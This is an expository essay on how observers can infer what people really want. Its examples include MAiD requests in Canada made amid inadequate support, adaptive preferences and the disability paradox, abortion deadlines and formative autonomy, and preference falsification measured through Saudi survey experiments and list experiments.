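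Regret would be stronger evidence if it came from sellers who were out of debt and in good health, because they would be unhappy with the exchange itself rather than with being misled or unlucky. Even then, their feelings might have changed over six years. The survey also had no comparison group of indebted people who kept their kidneys, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall in income the surgery caused.

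A seller who advises others against selling a kidney might still make the same choice again in the same position. He could think it a terrible thing to do and see no other way to satisfy a moneylender. He probably had no way to clear the debt without surgery, so neither the sale nor his regret shows how he would rank selling a kidney against, say, five years of repayments he could afford.

### Requests for assisted death in Canada

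Canada legalized medical assistance in dying, or MAiD, in 2016 for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable (now called Track 1). In 2021 Parliament passed Bill C-7, which extended MAiD to some people who were not near death (Track 2). A patient on either track must have a serious and incurable condition, be in an advanced state of irreversible decline, and be suffering intolerably in a way that nothing she considers acceptable can relieve. Her request must be voluntary and free of external pressure.

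Some patients who met these conditions have said they would rather have lived with better support. Wiebe and Mullin (2023), in *Decision-making in injustice*, describe a person with severe multiple chemical sensitivities, a condition in which everyday chemicals cause illness. The patient spent two years looking for housing that would make the condition tolerable, then asked for MAiD and received it in February 2022. Doctors had told officials that the patient's symptoms improved in cleaner air.

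Sathya Dhara Kovac, who had the degenerative nerve disease ALS, died by MAiD in October of the same year. *Hoping for MAiD* (Ishikura, 2026) recounts that Kovac could have had round-the-clock care only by moving into a long-term care home. She wanted to stay in her home with her dog, and she knew people who had died soon after moving into care. She wrote in her own obituary, "I could have had more time if I had more help."

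Like the man in the town without carers, Kovac could not get enough help at home. Her request showed only that she preferred death to the nursing home and to staying at home with too little help. She said that she did not prefer death to living at home with a carer.

The official figures suggest that such cases are a small share of the total, but don't show how small. Health Canada counted 15,343 MAiD deaths in 2023, of which 622 were on Track 2. *Does Allowing Track 2 MAiD Harm Disabled People?* (Abernethy, 2026) reports that more than 95 percent of the Track 2 patients had lost the ability to take part in meaningful activities. More than half had lived with their condition for over five years. Across both tracks, the records show only five people who needed disability support services and couldn't get them.

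That last figure probably misses some people. It covers disability support services, so it might not include someone who had a care worker but no safe place to live. Someone can also have access to a service that provides far too few hours. Kovac had some home care and complained that it wasn't enough.

Other researchers have examined whether poorer people are more likely to have an assisted death. *Barriers and Safeguards*, a Harvard Law Review note, found five studies, four from Canada and one from Switzerland, that compared recipients' estimated incomes with those of the wider population. None showed that people on low incomes were more likely to use assisted dying. In California in 2024, about 25 percent of recipients had no education beyond high school or no recorded education, compared with 37 percent of adults in the state.

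These comparisons are good evidence against the fear that assisted dying is mainly a response to poverty, but much weaker evidence about the reasons for particular requests. If 20 of the 622 Track 2 patients had asked to die because they couldn't afford decent housing, the average income of all MAiD recipients would hardly change. Poorer people also tend to have less access to health care, so their low uptake of assisted dying may partly reflect the difficulty of getting any service.

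The comparisons also mostly concern people who were close to death. A review committee set up by Ontario's chief coroner reported in 2024 that Track 2 patients in the province were more likely than Track 1 patients to have lived in its most deprived areas. The committee also described a woman with multiple chemical sensitivities who asked for MAiD largely because she couldn't find suitable housing.

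### Whether injustice makes a request less autonomous

Wiebe and Mullin argue that people in these conditions can be fully autonomous. Many understand their options, appreciate the consequences, and keep to a course they consider better than going on as they are. Treating them as incapable of deciding would repeat the prejudice that disabled people already face. It would also mistake a housing shortage for a fault in the patient's thinking, and do nothing to improve her housing. They conclude that doctors should assess these requests like any others, and that governments should fix the social conditions.

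In *Hard Choices*, Kious doubts that the concept of autonomy can settle the matter, because people often call a choice autonomous when they only mean that others should respect it. Kious uses "hard choice" for one that would normally harm the person making it, while Raskoff uses it for a choice between options that a person can't rank. Two of Kious's imaginary patients face hard choices in unjust conditions. Sally has treatable multiple sclerosis, but she has no insurance and can't pay for treatment. Tenzin is dying of cancer in great pain in rural Tibet, and his doctor has hemlock but no painkillers because supplies are distributed unjustly.

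Most people would be troubled if Sally received MAiD, but many would accept Tenzin's decision to take the hemlock. Kious explains the difference by asking whether anyone involved in the decision could reasonably remedy the situation. If Tenzin's doctor knew an official who would supply morphine for a small bribe, the doctor should get the morphine, and giving Tenzin hemlock instead would seem wrong. Tenzin might have the same pain and the same reasons in both versions, so the chance to bribe the official changes what his doctor ought to do without changing what Tenzin values.

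In *Assisted dying, disability and voluntariness under social injustice* (2026), Braun argues that a request for assisted dying isn't voluntary enough if it stems from suffering caused by an injustice that the state is responsible for and could remedy. The argument relies on the moral baseline from the debate about coercion. A state that unjustly withholds support while making assisted death available is like Nozick's slave owner, who offers to skip a beating he had no right to give.

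This explains why many people find it worse for a government to offer MAiD than housing, even if no official wants anyone to die. But it has an odd consequence if we treat voluntariness as a fact about the patient's mind. Two patients could have the same illness, options and reasons for wanting to die, but live in different countries, only one of which could afford to house them. Only the patient in that country would be making an involuntary request. The difference may matter for what each government should do, but it isn't evidence that the patients want different things.

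Abernethy rejects the general claim that structural coercion makes these requests non-autonomous. If it did, he argues, doctors could force treatment on a competent patient who refused life support because society had left her with no acceptable alternative, and few people would accept that. He also imagines someone who wants to flee a country that persecutes her ethnic group but would stay if the persecution stopped. He thinks it would be absurd for the government to close the border and claim to be respecting her autonomy because her choice to leave was coerced.

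The refugee example is persuasive about closing the border. It also shows why we can't use Abernethy's argument to work out what a person most wants, since the refugee flees although she would rather stay. Abernethy separately argues that patients who ask for Track 2 MAiD are probably right that their lives are very bad, because they know their own quality of life better than anyone else. That seems right about their lives now, but they may know much less about what life would be like with support they have never had.

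Disability-rights critics have several objections. Heidi Janz, a disability ethicist, argues in *For Such a Time as This* (2026) that the law gravely threatens old, poor and disabled people, and that people increasingly see MAiD as a solution to disabled people's suffering. Impact Ethics' *Moral and Intellectual Gymnastics in Defense of Canada’s Out-of-Control MAiD Regime* (2023) accuses Wiebe and Mullin of caring more about a supposed choice than about the person who felt driven to make it. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Are Amy Mullin and Michael Cholbi Experts on MAiD?* (2023) faults their idea of relational autonomy for being outdated and ignoring how power works.

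Disabled people don't all share these objections. Colburn (2022), in *Disability‐based arguments against assisted dying laws*, cites a survey of 140 British disability-rights organizations in which 4 percent explicitly opposed assisted dying, 4 percent were explicitly neutral and 84 percent had said nothing. Silence is hard to interpret, but polls have found that disabled people support assisted dying at roughly the same rate as the general population. Colburn also thinks it would be wrong to delay legalization until society treats disabled people justly, because people would go on suffering in the meantime.

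### What the request shows and whether to grant it

Both sides of this dispute accept that some people ask to die although they would rather live with proper support. Wiebe and Mullin say that each person in the cases they discuss indicated that MAiD was not their preferred choice. One of their critics, the physician and ethicist Quentin Genuis, says the same of a patient who lacked the mobility support he needed. According to Abernethy, this man would have withdrawn his request if his circumstances had changed. Much of the dispute is about what to call such a request and how doctors should respond to it.

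The answers to those two questions come in nearly every combination.

| | Can the request be autonomous or voluntary? | Should doctors be able to grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiebe and Mullin | Yes | Yes, on the usual conditions |
| Abernethy | Yes | Yes |
| Ishikura | Yes | Takes no position |
| Christie and Li | Yes | Autonomy doesn't settle it |
| Kious | Often unclear, and not decisive | Depends whether those involved can reasonably fix the problem |
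| Braun | Not sufficiently, if the state could remedy the injustice | Not under the usual standard of voluntariness |
| Colburn (2013) | Usually not | Possibly, since refusal also reduces autonomy |

Timothy Christie, an ethicist, and Madeline Li, a psychiatrist, replied to Wiebe and Mullin in *Medically assisted dying in Canada and unjust social conditions* (2024). They agree that people in unjust conditions can be autonomous, but object that Wiebe and Mullin assume that living in such conditions is the kind of suffering for which MAiD is an appropriate medical treatment. Someone could accept everything a patient says about her values and still think that a doctor should not be the one to solve her housing problem.

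Colburn (2013), by contrast, argues in *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions* that most decisions to die are non-voluntary on Olsaretti's test, including those of cancer patients in severe pain, because people make them to escape alternatives that really are unacceptable. But this doesn't mean a government should stop patients from acting on these decisions, since that would take away their control over the end of their lives and leave them in pain.

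Genuis's patient didn't receive MAiD and is now grateful. His gratitude shows that he values his life now and, together with what he said at the time, supports the view that he wanted to live. It doesn't show that denying MAiD was right for everyone in his position. Patients whose circumstances never improved may feel very differently, and some who were denied it may have died by suicide.

### Offering the missing option

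The most direct way to find out whether someone made a choice for lack of support is to provide the support and see whether they still make it. Colburn gives the example of someone who joins the army because he would otherwise be destitute. If the state guaranteed everyone a decent income, he might still enlist, but we could be more confident that he was doing it out of patriotism or a wish to see the world.

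Amir Farsoud, an Ontario man with severe back pain, applied for medical assistance in dying (MAiD) in 2022 because he was afraid of becoming homeless. After news outlets reported his story, strangers donated more than $60,000, and he no longer wanted to die. *There is no justification for euthanising the vulnerable* (spiked, 2023) says that Wiebe and Mullin see no problem with cases like his. But his change of mind fits their view that such patients would often prefer another option. His case is a strong argument for giving people money and housing, but it doesn't settle what a doctor should do when nobody provides them.

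Even Farsoud's case doesn't show whether housing alone was the missing option, because he received money and also a great deal of attention and kindness, any of which might have made the difference. Finding out would have required giving him housing and nothing else, which would have been cruel.

A request to die that persists after an offer of help is harder to interpret than one that stops. The patient may have wanted to die because of the illness itself, in which case better housing would not be enough. But she may also not believe the offer, or be too exhausted by years of applications to start again. She may have adapted to having so little that she no longer wants what would once have changed her mind. The offer may also be the wrong one, since someone who turns down a place in a nursing home may still want care in her own home, as Kovac's case shows.

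The offer also has to be real. Putting a patient on a three-year waiting list for housing, or telling them about a service, doesn't give them either one. Abernethy quotes critics who complain that Track 2 doesn't require the best standard treatments to be accessible to the patient. He replies, following the bioethicist Udo Schüklenk, that refusing MAiD won't make a health system more responsive. Both points seem right. A doctor can find out what a patient would do with better care only if someone can supply it, and for many patients the doctor can't.

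Doctors also can't simply postpone a decision until the support arrives. Wiebe and Mullin think it unacceptable to make people wait for their circumstances to improve before they can have MAiD, since that may mean months or years of intolerable suffering. A short trial of real support seems easy to justify if it can start at once and the patient agrees to it. If the decision were delayed indefinitely in the hope of social reform, an observer would learn nothing from the delay until the reform happened.

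Adding an option can also make it clearer that someone wants to live. Colburn argues in *Autonomy, voluntariness and assisted dying* (2020) that legalizing assisted death can benefit people who don't want it, because having the option can allow them to choose other things voluntarily. If a disabled woman could have an assisted death and decides against it, we have better evidence that she prefers her present life to dying than we would if she had no such option. Her decision doesn't show that she is getting the care she needs.

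## Preferences that adapt to what is available

After a few years in a nursing home, the man whose town had no carers might stop wanting one. This would be an adaptive preference, meaning one partly shaped by the limits on his options. An observer who knew exactly what his options were and heard him rank them honestly might still not know what he would want if he had always had more options.

### When wants depend on the options

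Economists usually write the utility a person gets from an option x as u(x), and assume it stays the same whatever else is on offer. To allow for adaptation, we can write it as u(x, S), where S is the set of options the person is used to. Suppose three men live in the nursing home. The invented numbers show how much each wants each option.

| | Nursing home | Home alone | Home with a carer, while the town has none | Home with a carer, if carers came |
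|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Leon | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Ted | 5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Arthur never wanted a carer, Leon has stopped wanting one, and Ted still does. All three chose the nursing home over living alone. Ted would say that he would rather have a carer, but Arthur and Leon would both sincerely say that they prefer the nursing home. Their choices don't distinguish Arthur from Leon either, because Leon's present numbers predict what he will choose from his present options equally well whether or not those numbers have changed.

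Watching Leon choose from other sets of options would help, but only if we say in advance how the available options change what he wants. Otherwise we could explain any choice by supposing that he most wanted whatever he picked from each set, and we couldn't predict what he would pick from a new one.

### Sour grapes and character planning

The philosopher Jon Elster made the problem famous with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour grapes* (Elster, 1983, republished 2016), he asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society when a lack of options may have produced those wants. A utilitarian who looked only at the fox's wants would say that he loses nothing by going without the grapes, even though he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them.

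People can also want something because it is out of reach, which Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, calls a counter-adaptive preference. So when people talk about an option they can't have, they may understate or overstate how much they would want it if it were available.

Elster objects to some adjustments, but not to what he calls character planning, in which a person recognizes her limits and deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. For example, a runner whose knees have given out might try to learn to love swimming.

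It is hard to say exactly how character planning differs from the fox's adaptation. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of the distinction in Elster's work and rejects them all. The first is that adaptation is a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the formation of most preferences, including the ordinary desire for food or sleep. The third is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while preferences about one's own preferences shape planned ones. Colburn answers this with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. If she suppressed them, she would be acting on a preference about her preferences, but she would hardly be more autonomous for it.

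Colburn's own answer is that adaptation involves covert influence, where the person can't be aware of what explains her preference. The fox presumably couldn't keep believing the grapes were sour if he realized he believed it only because they were out of reach. But the runner knows why she took up swimming and enjoys it anyway.

This seems a good way to decide whose preference it is. But the runner's love of swimming is no better evidence of what she would choose with healthy knees than the fox's remark is of what he would choose if he could reach the grapes. She is more useful to an observer because she remembers what she gave up and can talk about it.

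Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes the two differently, arguing that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. Colburn explains that, on this account, someone with sour grapes stops wanting a particular thing without reconsidering what makes things of that kind good. An observer could look for this mismatch by offering the fable's fox similar grapes from a lower vine. But a fox that had stopped wanting grapes altogether would show no mismatch, and Colburn agrees with a critic that Bovens's account misses some important kinds of adaptation.

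### Which adaptations discredit a preference

The most common worry is about deprivation. Sen and Williams (1982) observe in *Utilitarianism and beyond* that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may not think of desiring it because of inexperience or social conditioning. Sen and Martha Nussbaum have raised the same concern about poor countries, where people used to having very little may not ask for much, which makes reform less likely. They would judge how people are doing by what those people can do and be, such as whether they can live in good health, as well as by what they say they want.

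Serene Khader, another philosopher, narrows the category. On her account, an adaptive preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we would expect her to give it up in better ones. A woman who eats last and least because she thinks her health matters less than her husband's would probably qualify, but the runner wouldn't. The idea of flourishing involves a judgment about what is good for people, which others may dispute. But the expectation that the woman would change her mind is a claim about her own wants, which someone could test.

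Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. He judges a preference by how the person herself appraises it, so one that began with a lack of options can still be worth pursuing. Bruckner and Khader could disagree about the woman who eats last and both be partly right about the evidence. If she endorses the habit on reflection, she values self-denial now, but if she would drop it in a household with enough food and more equal treatment, an observer shouldn't expect her to keep valuing self-denial there.

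Elizabeth Barnes objects that people use the label "adaptive preference" to dismiss what disabled people tell them. When a disabled woman says her life is good and she doesn't wish to be different, listeners who assume that disability is bad for people take her answer as proof of how thoroughly she has adapted. But she might say this either because she has adapted to a bad life or because her life is good, so her answer can't show that she has adapted. The listeners' conclusion comes from their own assumption. A straight observer could use the same reasoning to dismiss a gay man who is glad to be gay. Some people surely do adapt to bad conditions, but an observer needs better evidence of this than the fact that they disagree with him.

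Heidarifar (2026), in *Before we judge the preference*, thinks bioethicists are too quick to ask whether to accept or override a preference of this kind. She would first ask how the preference came to make sense in the person's circumstances, whether the person has realistic alternatives, and, if not, what would have to change to make other options livable. Suppose a woman who can barely walk says she doesn't want a wheelchair. She lives on the third floor of a building without a lift, where a wheelchair would be of little use. A doctor who asked Heidarifar's questions would learn that the woman's refusal may have more to do with the stairs than with wheelchairs, and that a ground-floor flat might change her mind. The questions turn a vague suspicion of adaptation into a guess that someone could check, though Heidarifar says they don't lead to a single answer about what to do.

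### What patients say about their own health

People with serious illnesses and disabilities often report a much better quality of life than outsiders expect. Researchers call this the disability paradox. Either the patients have adapted, or outsiders are bad at imagining the patients' lives, or both.

The patients' reports of their moods seem to be accurate. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes several studies that tested this. In one, dialysis patients and healthy people recorded their moods whenever a handheld computer beeped, at random times over a week, and the two groups differed only slightly. In another, researchers phoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half that the call came from their own clinic, and the other half that it was a general survey by a local university. Both groups reported the same satisfaction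 with life, so the patients don't seem to have been exaggerating their satisfaction for their doctors. A third study tested whether patients use rating scales more generously, by asking them to rate 26 other circumstances, such as dandruff and a long commute. The patients rated these much as healthy people did.

But being happy in a condition is different from not minding it. To measure how much people mind, health economists use a method called the time trade-off. Zameska (2019), in *Valuing Health*, gives the example of someone who considers eight years in full health as good as ten years with diabetes. The value of living with diabetes is then:

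healthy years ÷ years with the condition = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8

People with a colostomy pass waste through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Loewenstein and Ubel report that when researchers asked colostomy patients to imagine having ten years to live, the median patient would have given up 18 months to have normal bowels again. Yet their moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys. Most of these patients have adapted emotionally but still want their health back, so this is not a case of sour grapes, in which people stop wanting what they can't have.

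Even so, people who have a condition usually consider it less bad than people without it do. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith and colleagues, 2006) compared 95 people who had a colostomy, 100 whose surgeons had since reversed it, and 567 members of the public recruited online. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* (Jeong and Cairns, 2016) gives the values, and the last column converts them to a ten-year life.

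| | Value of life with a colostomy | Years given up out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Has a colostomy now | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| Used to have one | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| Member of the public | 0.63 | 3.7 |

If the public's figure were low only because of inexperience, the former patients should have agreed with the current ones. The study's explanation is that former patients didn't accurately remember life with a colostomy and relied on a theory of how it must have affected them. Another possibility is that what people want depends on the state they are in, so patients who recover adapt to being healthy.

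A later study by some of the same researchers suggests a third explanation, that the hope of getting better may keep patients from adapting. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed 71 patients for six months after surgery to create a colostomy or a similar opening, which was permanent for 30 of them and potentially reversible for 41. On a seven-point scale, life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 among patients with permanent openings and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among the others. On a second measure, a ladder from 0 to 10, patients with permanent openings rose from 5.57 to 6.89, while the others again showed no improvement.

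Everyone in the 2006 study who had recovered must have had a reversible colostomy. Perhaps they never got used to it and accurately remembered that it was miserable. The later study measured satisfaction rather than trade-offs, and only 33 patients gave usable answers at both the start and the end. Still, it makes the 2006 comparison weaker evidence of faulty memory.

The public mispredicts how patients feel. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an exercise in which people thought about how their feelings had faded after good and bad events in their lives. Afterwards, they rated the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg higher. But in a later experiment, the exercise didn't change how many years of life people would give up, or how great a risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions. So correcting their predictions of mood didn't close the gap between the public's valuations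 and patients'.

Patients make mistakes about the future too. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) found that people with new disabilities expected to improve considerably but later reported little improvement. Living with a disease also doesn't always lead people to value life with it more highly. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn’s disease* (2019), patients valued life with severe bowel disease at 0.73 and the public valued it at 0.65, but both groups gave mild disease almost the same value.

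Patients adapt to their condition, and healthy people underestimate that adaptation. Both facts seem to contribute to the difference in what the two groups would give up for a cure, but neither explains all of it.

Curing a colostomy for ten years is worth 1.6 years of healthy life by the patients' figure and 3.7 by the public's. *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?* points out that using valuations from people who have adapted can make an illness seem hardly worth treating. Using the public's valuations avoids this problem but relies on people who have never lived with the condition.

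### Choices that create a preference

So far, the question has been what someone would have wanted under other conditions. Raskoff argues in *Abortion Restrictions and Formative Autonomy* (2024) that sometimes a person has no overall preference until she forms one while choosing. Raskoff calls the freedom to do this formative autonomy, and thinks it matters most in choices that may change what kind of person someone becomes.

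Her main example is a Texas law that, from September 2021, banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. Some patients had to decide what to do at the same appointment where they learned they were pregnant. Clinics described women who came back for the pills, left without them, and phoned later that day in a panic to ask whether it was too late.

Raskoff accepts that some of these women had a preference and needed time to discover it. Others faced a hard choice in her sense, so they did not yet have an overall preference to discover.

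Predicting what she will prefer later may not settle the decision for a woman in that position. Raskoff cites the Turnaway Study, which recruited nearly 1,000 women who sought abortions at 30 American clinics between 2008 and 2010. Some got one, and others were just past the clinic's time limit and had to carry the pregnancy to term. After five years, according to Raskoff, about 95 percent of each group did not regret the outcome. A woman who knew these figures could predict that she would probably be content either way, but she would still need time to make up her mind. Raskoff doesn't think even a perfectly accurate forecast of the woman's decision could replace making it.

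These figures also show the risk of inferring past wants from present contentment. All of these women had sought an abortion, so an observer who met the mothers five years later and took their lack of regret as a sign that they had wanted a baby at the time would be wrong about nearly all of them. Their lack of regret also does not show that they now think being turned away was for the best, since it is hard for a mother to wish she had never had a child she loves.

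Raskoff's argument also complicates the use of Bayes' rule. If W stands for "she prefers to continue the pregnancy", then "not W" is true if she prefers to end it, but also if she doesn't yet prefer either. So an observer who finds W improbable can't conclude that she wants an abortion.

A woman facing a hard choice still has values, but she hasn't settled how much each counts against the others. She may always have wanted to be a parent, and also care about her career and the children she already has. How much an observer could predict depends on how people settle such things, and philosophers disagree about that. Ruth Chang thinks a person can commit herself to one consideration by an act of will, in which case there may be nothing to predict from. Raskoff finds this hard to reconcile with the need for time to decide, because it isn't clear what the person would be thinking about. On a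 view Raskoff draws from David Schmidtz, she chooses between preferences by asking which would better serve some larger aim, such as having something to live for. Laura Ekstrom thinks she should adopt the preference that fits best with her most long-standing and mutually supporting ones. If either of these last two views is right, someone who knew her very well could make a reasonable guess.

A rushed choice may neither reveal a preference nor create one. One woman from Texas, who got an abortion in another state while the law was in force, wrote that there had been "no time to decide" and that she had dissociated from it all. But when asked later, a woman who decided freely may sound just like one who adapted to an outcome the deadline forced on her.

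### Testing for adaptation

One test is to widen the options and see what the person chooses. If carers came to the town and Leon hired one after years of saying he didn't want to, he had probably adapted to the lack of carers. The test depends on what Leon said earlier, because Ted, who never stopped wanting a carer, would hire one too. Even then, Leon might have hired one because his health had changed or because he was curious.

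If Leon stays where he is, that doesn't show he is like Arthur, because he may have sold his house, grown fond of the staff or lost the confidence to live at home. An adaptation can outlast the conditions that caused it, and a short trial would not detect an adaptation that takes years to wear off.

Comparing groups avoids some of these problems. Suppose that 30 percent of men in this town use a carer when carers first arrive, while 60 percent of similar men do in the next town, which has always had carers. If the towns are otherwise alike, past scarcity still affects about 30 in every 100 men in this town. We can't tell from the comparison which men these are, or separate adaptation from habit and distrust of the new service. The men in the next town have also adapted to their options, as everyone does, so treating the wants people have with more options as their true ones requires a reason,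 such as Khader's appeal to flourishing.

An observer can also look at when a preference changed. The fox wanted the grapes until he found that he couldn't reach them, which is strong evidence that his preference adapted to what he could get. But people sometimes learn something about a thing that makes them stop wanting it at about the time they lose it. And someone who has been poor all her life has no earlier preference to compare with her present one.

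Colburn's idea of covert influence suggests telling the person what might explain her preference and seeing whether she keeps it. If she gives it up, she may have adapted without knowing it. But a patient might also give up a preference because a doctor has told her that her contentment isn't real, which is close to what Barnes fears. A preference she keeps may have become part of her, whatever its origin.

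Some tests could also hurt the people who take part. Unlike the other patients in *Happily Hopeless*, those who could expect a reversal didn't become more satisfied. Telling Leon that carers are on the way might make him want something again that he had learned to live without, and if the carers never came, he could be less happy than before.

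## Statements made under social pressure and how others read them

Leon was at least sincere when he said he preferred the nursing home. Another resident might say the same thing only because a nurse is listening. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misreporting what one wants because of how others will react. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a definition in which a person's private preference is the one she "would express in the absence of social pressures", and she falsifies it by conveying a different one. Hypothetical bias is a separate problem because it can arise without an audience.

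### Why people misreport

In Kuran's model, a person deciding what to say about a public issue wants the policy she privately prefers, the satisfaction of speaking her mind, and good treatment from others. In a large group, her policy preference hardly affects what she says, because one person's statement is unlikely to change the policy. She therefore weighs speaking her mind against protecting her reputation. But *Quick Take* quotes Kuran's observation that people sometimes oppose a popular policy knowing that they are powerless and will suffer for it, because they value showing integrity.

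Suppose people in a town state how strict its alcohol rules should be, from 0 to 100. One woman privately favors 30, but her neighbors would most approve of 80. If her discomfort at misreporting and the damage to her reputation both grow with the square of the distance, her best statement is:

statement = (private view + r × approved view) ÷ (1 + r)

Here r is the weight she gives her reputation relative to speaking her mind. If she privately favors 30 and r is 4, she says 70. A second woman who privately favors 60 and gives the two equal weight also says 70. A listener who knew exactly what the neighbors approved of still couldn't tell the two women apart. But if he knew that everybody in town had an r of 4, he could work back from 70 to exactly 30.

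When people misreport their views, a majority can fail to realize it is one. For example, ten neighbors might all privately want looser alcohol rules. The first will say so whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak only after hearing two people, the fourth after hearing three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to hear nine. Only the first neighbor speaks, so the other nine appear to disagree with him or not to care. If the second neighbor becomes slightly braver and needs to hear only one person, she speaks too. The third has then heard two people and speaks, followed by the fourth, and so on until all ten have spoken. Public support rises from 10 percent to 100 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about the rules.

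Duffy and Lafky (2018), in *Living a Lie*, tested this idea with a laboratory game that rewarded players both for expressing their assigned private preference and for conforming. Even after most players held what had been the minority opinion, they could keep publicly backing the former majority opinion because they didn't know how many others had changed. How soon they switched depended on the relative rewards for honesty and conformity.

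### Saudi men and their neighbors

Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a situation in which most people hold an opinion but wrongly think that most others don't. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes an experiment on whether this was true of Saudi men's views about working women. In October 2017, 500 married men aged 18 to 35 came to a hotel in Riyadh and sat in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. On average, each man knew half of his group. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. About three-quarters guessed too low.

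Next, the researchers showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. The service was chosen by 23 percent of the men who had not seen the figure and 32 percent of those who had. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbors' support.

The figure might have changed some men's own opinions, but the effect was the same size among men who had already been in favor. Three to five months later, about 16 percent of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home in the meantime, compared with 6 percent of the uninformed men. The study was too small to show whether more wives had actually found work.

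So a husband who turned down the job service may have been responding to disapproval that mostly didn't exist. An observer who took his choice as a sign that he opposed women working would often have been wrong. Yet about two-thirds of the informed men still preferred $5. A man can agree that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to take a job, and some of the wives were already working from home or may not have wanted the service.

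The sign-ups are also weak evidence of what the wives wanted. A second experiment gave better evidence. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. Only 18 percent chose the malls. When the company first told women that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home, the share was 15 percentage points higher. Some women evidently turned down the better-paid job because they overestimated how many people would object.

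The men's mistake seems to persist because they don't talk about the subject. In another survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, men who often discussed it with male friends and relatives had only small misperceptions, while those who rarely did had very large ones. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a later survey of students at King Saud University that largely reproduced the underestimation. But the survey found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family, so generalizing from the question about permission would be risky.

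### Students who expect an audience

Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, compared what people say in private with what they say in public. Between 2019 and 2023, 1,699 undergraduates at two University of California campuses rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements on subjects such as Confederate statues, reparations for slavery and blackface at Halloween. Braghieri randomly assigned students to a group whose answers were completely anonymous or a group that had reason to think other students would see their answers. In the final round, students in the public group saw their names on the screen and had to acknowledge that about 200 others would get their individual answers.

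On average, the public answers were about 0.13 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. For individual statements, the shift was between 0.11 and 0.33 points on the 11-point scale. Answers about neutral subjects, such as import tariffs and the one-cent coin, didn't detectably change. The shift was larger, at 0.24 standard deviations, in the first round alone, which Braghieri (2021) reported in a working paper.

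These small changes matter little for estimating the average opinion on campus, but they matter much more for learning what a particular student thinks. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* that the public answers were 30 to 50 percent less informative than the private ones.

Braghieri measured this partly by testing how well students' answers predicted their donations. Before the survey in the final round, and before they knew which group they were in, students decided how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to Athlete Ally, which campaigns for transgender women to compete in women's sports. Given one student who donated and one who did not, a statistical model using private answers about transgender athletes would rate the donor as the likelier giver about 83 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent using public answers and 50 percent by guessing. Public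 answers were also worse at predicting which students called themselves Democrats, at 75 percent compared with 82 percent for private answers.

A small average shift can destroy this much information because students differ in how much they change their answers under pressure. Braghieri calls the result "scrambling". As with the two women who both said 70, a listener can't tell an honest 8 from a 6 that a nervous student raised by two points. If every student had added two points, a careful listener could have subtracted them. But independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats, so the campus looked more united than it was.

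The private answers are a better guide to what students value than the public ones, but they aren't perfect. Someone who likes to think of herself as tolerant may exaggerate her tolerance even when nobody will see her answer.

### Counting views without asking for them

A citizen of a dictatorship may not believe a promise of anonymity that an American student probably could. Survey researchers have a method for such cases, called a list experiment.

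The researchers first divide respondents into two groups at random. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, and each person reports how many she agrees with, but not which ones. The other group sees the same four statements plus the sensitive one, and also reports only a number. Suppose the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7. Because chance made the groups alike, the extra 0.6 must come from the added statement:

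share who agree = 2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6, or 60 percent

Someone who answers "three" has not revealed which three statements she agrees with. The researchers learn what share of the group agrees with the sensitive statement, but not whether any one person does, unless she agrees with all of the statements or none. Bursztyn and colleagues used this method to check their national survey of Saudi men. They estimated support for women working outside the home at 80 percent with this method and 82 percent by asking directly, so the men didn't seem to be feigning support.

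Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, applied the method in Russia. In January 2015, 86 percent of respondents told interviewers that they supported Vladimir Putin's activities. The researchers also randomly split the respondents into two groups. One group said how many politicians they supported from a list of three, and the other from the same list plus Putin. The averages were 1.11 and 1.92, which implies 81 percent support for Putin. Most of his support therefore appeared to be genuine.

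Privacy makes the estimate less precise. With about 1,600 respondents, the confidence interval around the 81 percent estimate ran from 70 to 91 percent, compared with 85 to 88 percent for the direct question. The method also fails to protect a respondent who supports nobody on the longer list, because answering "zero" reveals that she doesn't support Putin. If everyone who answered "one" had really supported nobody and been afraid to say so, Putin's support would have been about 45 percent. The researchers thought this implausible, since some of those people must have supported Putin and nobody else.

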